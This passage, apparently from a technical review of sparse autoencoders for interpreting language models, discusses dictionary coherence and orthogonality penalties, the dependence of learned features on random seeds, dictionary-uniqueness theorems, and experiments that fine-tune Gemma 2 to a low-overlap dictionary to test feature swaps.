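| ReLU with an ℓ1 penalty | 0.549 | 0.784 | 0.517 | 0.704 |
| BatchTopK | 0.354 | 0.843 | 0.327 | 0.769 |
| Matryoshka | 0.148 | 0.811 | 0.149 | 0.722 |
| OrtSAE | 0.112 | 0.836 | 0.107 | 0.762 |

A Gaussian estimate gives random columns a score of about 0.09 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions and 0.07 in Llama's 4,096. OrtSAE therefore removes most of the overlap beyond chance, and it lowers explained variance by 0.007. Replacing the activation at layer 12 of Gemma with the reconstruction raises the model's loss from 2.4533 to 2.5312 with BatchTopK and to 2.5319 with OrtSAE. A version of OrtSAE that computes the penalty only at every fifth step took 4% to 11% longer to train than BatchTopK. The penalty also lowered the absorption rate at layer 20 of Gemma from 0.220 to 0.095.

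BatchTopK and OrtSAE fit the same activations almost equally well, yet the overlap of their columns differs by a factor of three. The activations therefore hardly constrain the dictionary's coherence, so a high value is weak evidence about the model, as is a low value produced by the penalty. Benchmark scores don't show which dictionary is closer to the truth either, since Shi and colleagues point out that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random initial values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

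Even the lower overlap is far too high for the coherence theorem to cover the 70 or so features that the autoencoders use per token. The mutual coherence $\mu$ is at least as large as the average in the table, so the theorem guarantees at most $k = 4$ for the Gemma OrtSAE dictionary and $k = 5$ for the Llama one. The true limits are probably lower, since $\mu$ depends on the worst pair. No dictionary of these shapes could reach 70, because the Welch bound caps the guarantee at 24 for Gemma and 33 for Llama. The penalty also ignores negative cosines, which count towards $\mu$, but this matters less here than it would in general because the autoencoder's activations are never negative.

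Part of the raw overlap may come from the choice of coordinates. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) measures overlap with a different inner product, equivalent to multiplying the dictionary $D$ on the left by $(DD^\top)^{-1/2}$, and finds the columns approximately orthogonal. But this multiplication turns any dictionary of full rank into a tight frame. If the new columns have similar lengths, their mean squared cosine is close to the Welch minimum whatever the autoencoder learned. Parallel columns also stay parallel, so the finding is little evidence about the pairs that overlap most.

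Some overlap between dictionary directions may also be correct, because the model may store related features, such as "cat" and "dog", in overlapping directions. If it does, penalizing overlap between every pair of directions pushes the dictionary away from the model's features. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduces an autoencoder based on matching pursuit for features that form a hierarchy, where directions on different levels should be nearly perpendicular but directions on the same level may overlap.

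### Different seeds, different features

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random seeds learn partly different dictionaries, even when column order is ignored. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the data and its order fixed and changed only the initial weights. They matched the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a match as shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions had cosines of at least 0.7. Two runs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them. Two runs with 32,768 features on Pythia-160M shared 42%, and across nine runs about 35% of features appeared in only one. Larger dictionaries and more active features lowered the agreement, and longer training raised it.

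The coherence theorem gives a condition under which $h$ determines the sparse code $x$ when the dictionary is known. Seed dependence raises the harder question of whether many activations together determine the dictionary, so the theorem is not grounds for blaming seed dependence on coherence.

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that if every $2k$ columns of the true dictionary are linearly independent, and the data contain enough suitable $k$-sparse combinations of its columns, then every other $k$-sparse coding of the data uses the same columns, up to order and scale. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the result to noisy data and partly to estimates with more columns than the true dictionary. The 2011 theorem uses $k\binom{N}{k}^2$ samples, where $N$ is the number of features.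 For 32,768 features with two active at a time, that is about $6 \times 10^{17}$ samples, compared with the 8 billion tokens Paulo and Belrose trained on.

These theorems can't explain the disagreement by themselves, because they give only sufficient conditions, and two runs may still agree when a condition fails. They also assume that each solution fits the data exactly or nearly so. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that an autoencoder with exactly $k$ active features and zero reconstruction error has a spark above $2k$, but the autoencoders in the table leave 16% to 30% of the variance unexplained. Training may also never reach the best solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which is not convex and has many local optima, so two runs can settle on different dictionaries even when the data allow only one perfect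 fit.

Measurements are also evidence against high coherence as the main cause. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each keeping the 64 largest activations per token. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a column with a cosine of 0.7 or more to it, and unstable if at most 5% did. They found that 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. For ReLU autoencoders with an ℓ1 penalty and a similar number of active features, 81% were stable and 0.3% unstable, though these autoencoders explained less variance (0.833 against 0.892). Yet when Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on other models, the columns of the ℓ1 autoencoders overlapped the most.

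Within a single dictionary, too, crowded features recur more often across seeds. Lim and colleagues, who had expected the opposite, measured crowding as a feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable feature from Pythia-70M, the stable one was more crowded about 82% of the time. They also checked that crowded features weren't simply matching some nearby direction in the other dictionary. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation near zero. The evidence covers only small models, up to 410 million parameters, and every run saw the data in the same order.

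Linear dependence is a better candidate than coherence for explaining why some features don't reappear across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 80 in general position and 20 confined to a single plane, with eight active at a time. Autoencoders with different seeds nearly always recovered the 80, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, so this dictionary's spark is at most 3, while the spark condition for uniqueness at $k = 8$ requires more than 16. A few other directions in the plane can reproduce every combination of the 20, so the original ones can't be identified from the data.

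This also suggests how crowding and stability can occur together. Ten columns with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair are crowded but linearly independent, so they can still be distinguished from the data. The three vectors at 120° in the plane have cosines of −0.5, the same magnitude, but are linearly dependent.

In real dictionaries, the unstable features occupy fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones and span much the same subspace from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues note that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature arises in this way. About 8% of features were still unstable even after training on 10 billion tokens.

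Seed dependence therefore limits what we can conclude from a single dictionary, but the dictionary isn't entirely arbitrary. Removing unstable features barely changed the reconstruction, and autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised GPT-2 had few stable features. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that larger autoencoders recover a growing set of stable features in two embedding models. This is compatible with the falling percentages, because 30% of 131,000 features is more than 42% of 32,768.

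An analyst who wants the overlap to reflect the model should therefore train several autoencoders and compute cosines among the columns that recur across them. Some bias will remain because every run has the same objective, which may be the only reason a column for "red square" recurs.

### Earlier penalties on network weights

Researchers penalised overlapping weights before sparse autoencoders became popular. Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, added several such penalties to the training of image classifiers and reported higher accuracy and more stable training. One targets mutual coherence, and another, named after restricted isometry, penalises the largest absolute eigenvalue of $A^\top A - I$.

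For unit columns, that eigenvalue is $\delta_N$, the restricted isometry constant for all $N$ columns together. It can be small only if the matrix has no more columns than rows. With 65,536 unit columns in 2,304 dimensions, some eigenvalue of the Gram matrix is at least $65{,}536/2{,}304 \approx 28$, so $\delta_N$ is at least 27. Minimising $\delta_N$ would produce a tight frame, but a tight frame may still contain duplicate columns, so this would not ensure that $\delta_k$ is small at small $k$.

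Korznikov and colleagues relate their penalty to earlier methods for decorrelating ordinary network weights, including a 2021 method that widens the smallest angles between weight vectors. For autoencoders, *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises the inner products between each feature's encoder direction and the decoder directions of other features. These inner products determine the error of a linear read-out. The penalty also greatly reduced the number of dead features, which never become active.

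### Fitting the model to a low-overlap dictionary

Miller and colleagues changed both the language model and the dictionary. They started from an existing autoencoder inserted after layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. It has 65,536 features and keeps the 20 largest activations per token. Their method has two stages, each a single pass over MetaMathQA, a set of mathematical word problems with solutions.

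1. Fine-tune the autoencoder to reconstruct activations, with an added penalty of $\lambda\sum_{i<j}\langle a_i, a_j\rangle^2$. To save computation, each step covers only 1,024 randomly drawn features.
2. Freeze the decoder, pass all of the model's activations through the autoencoder, and fine-tune the model's attention layers and the rest of the autoencoder to predict the text.

After the second stage, layer 14 receives exactly a sum of at most 20 decoder columns plus a constant vector. The dictionary's coherence is therefore a property of the modified model at that point in the network rather than of an estimate, but it is still weak evidence about the original Gemma.

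Miller and colleagues compared no penalty with $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$. The overlap fell steadily as the penalty grew. Accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, didn't differ significantly between the four models, and neither did the scores for how well short descriptions matched the features. But the model with the largest penalty used only about two thirds as many features as the model without a penalty.

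The main experiment tested whether an analyst can change one feature without disturbing others. The researchers identified 12 features for male first names and chose 30 GSM8K problems about men. For each pair of names, they switched off the feature for the name in the problem and inserted the other name's feature with a strength of 200, which gave 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in 74.9% of outputs with the strictest penalty and in 62.2% without one. The old name almost always disappeared with or without the penalty, and accuracy on the problems didn't change significantly. Preserved accuracy is only modest evidence that the change was isolated, because the name has no effect on the arithmetic, as the paper acknowledges.

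Two further measures compare the output before and after the swap. Retained wording is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both outputs in the same order, though not necessarily adjacent, as a share of the original output's length. Feature shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the features active in the two outputs, and lower is better. The researchers repeated the test with animals and locations.

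| Penalty $\lambda$ | Names: wording | Names: shift | Animals: wording | Animals: shift | Locations: wording | Locations: shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

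For names, both weaker penalties did worse than no penalty on both measures. The strongest penalty did better, but the gain in retained wording is small and its confidence interval slightly overlaps the unpenalised model's. For animals, retained wording rose with every increase in the penalty, while for locations it was highest with no penalty. Miller and colleagues trained one autoencoder per penalty strength and computed their intervals by resampling the examples, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs. That variation could account for some of the uneven pattern.

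A replication on Llama 3.2 1B, with 14,336 features, supports the main result. The inserted name appeared more often as the penalty grew, and the two strictest penalties also removed the old name more reliably. Accuracy was somewhat lower with stricter penalties, though not significantly.

The penalty fits the paper's theory of interventions, which bounds the average error by the mean squared cosine, but it is poorly suited to the paper's uniqueness theorem, which requires a low maximum cosine. A given pair of features falls into the same sample of 1,024 only about once in 4,100 steps. Even with random unit columns, the squared cosines of the roughly 524,000 pairs in a sample would sum to about 227. An exact duplicate adds 1 to that sum, less than half a percent, yet it makes $\mu$ equal to 1, and uniqueness fails. Miller and colleagues report the summed overlap for samples of active features,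 but not the largest cosine in any of the trained dictionaries.

The theorem would be very hard to satisfy in any case. For 20 active features it requires $\mu$ below $1/39 \approx 0.026$, and the Welch bound rules out any $\mu$ below 0.020 for this shape. Random columns would have a $\mu$ of about 0.13, for which the theorem covers at most 4 active features. By Guha's fit, columns optimised only for low coherence would reach about 0.043, which raises the limit to 12, but a sparse autoencoder's columns also have to reconstruct the activations.
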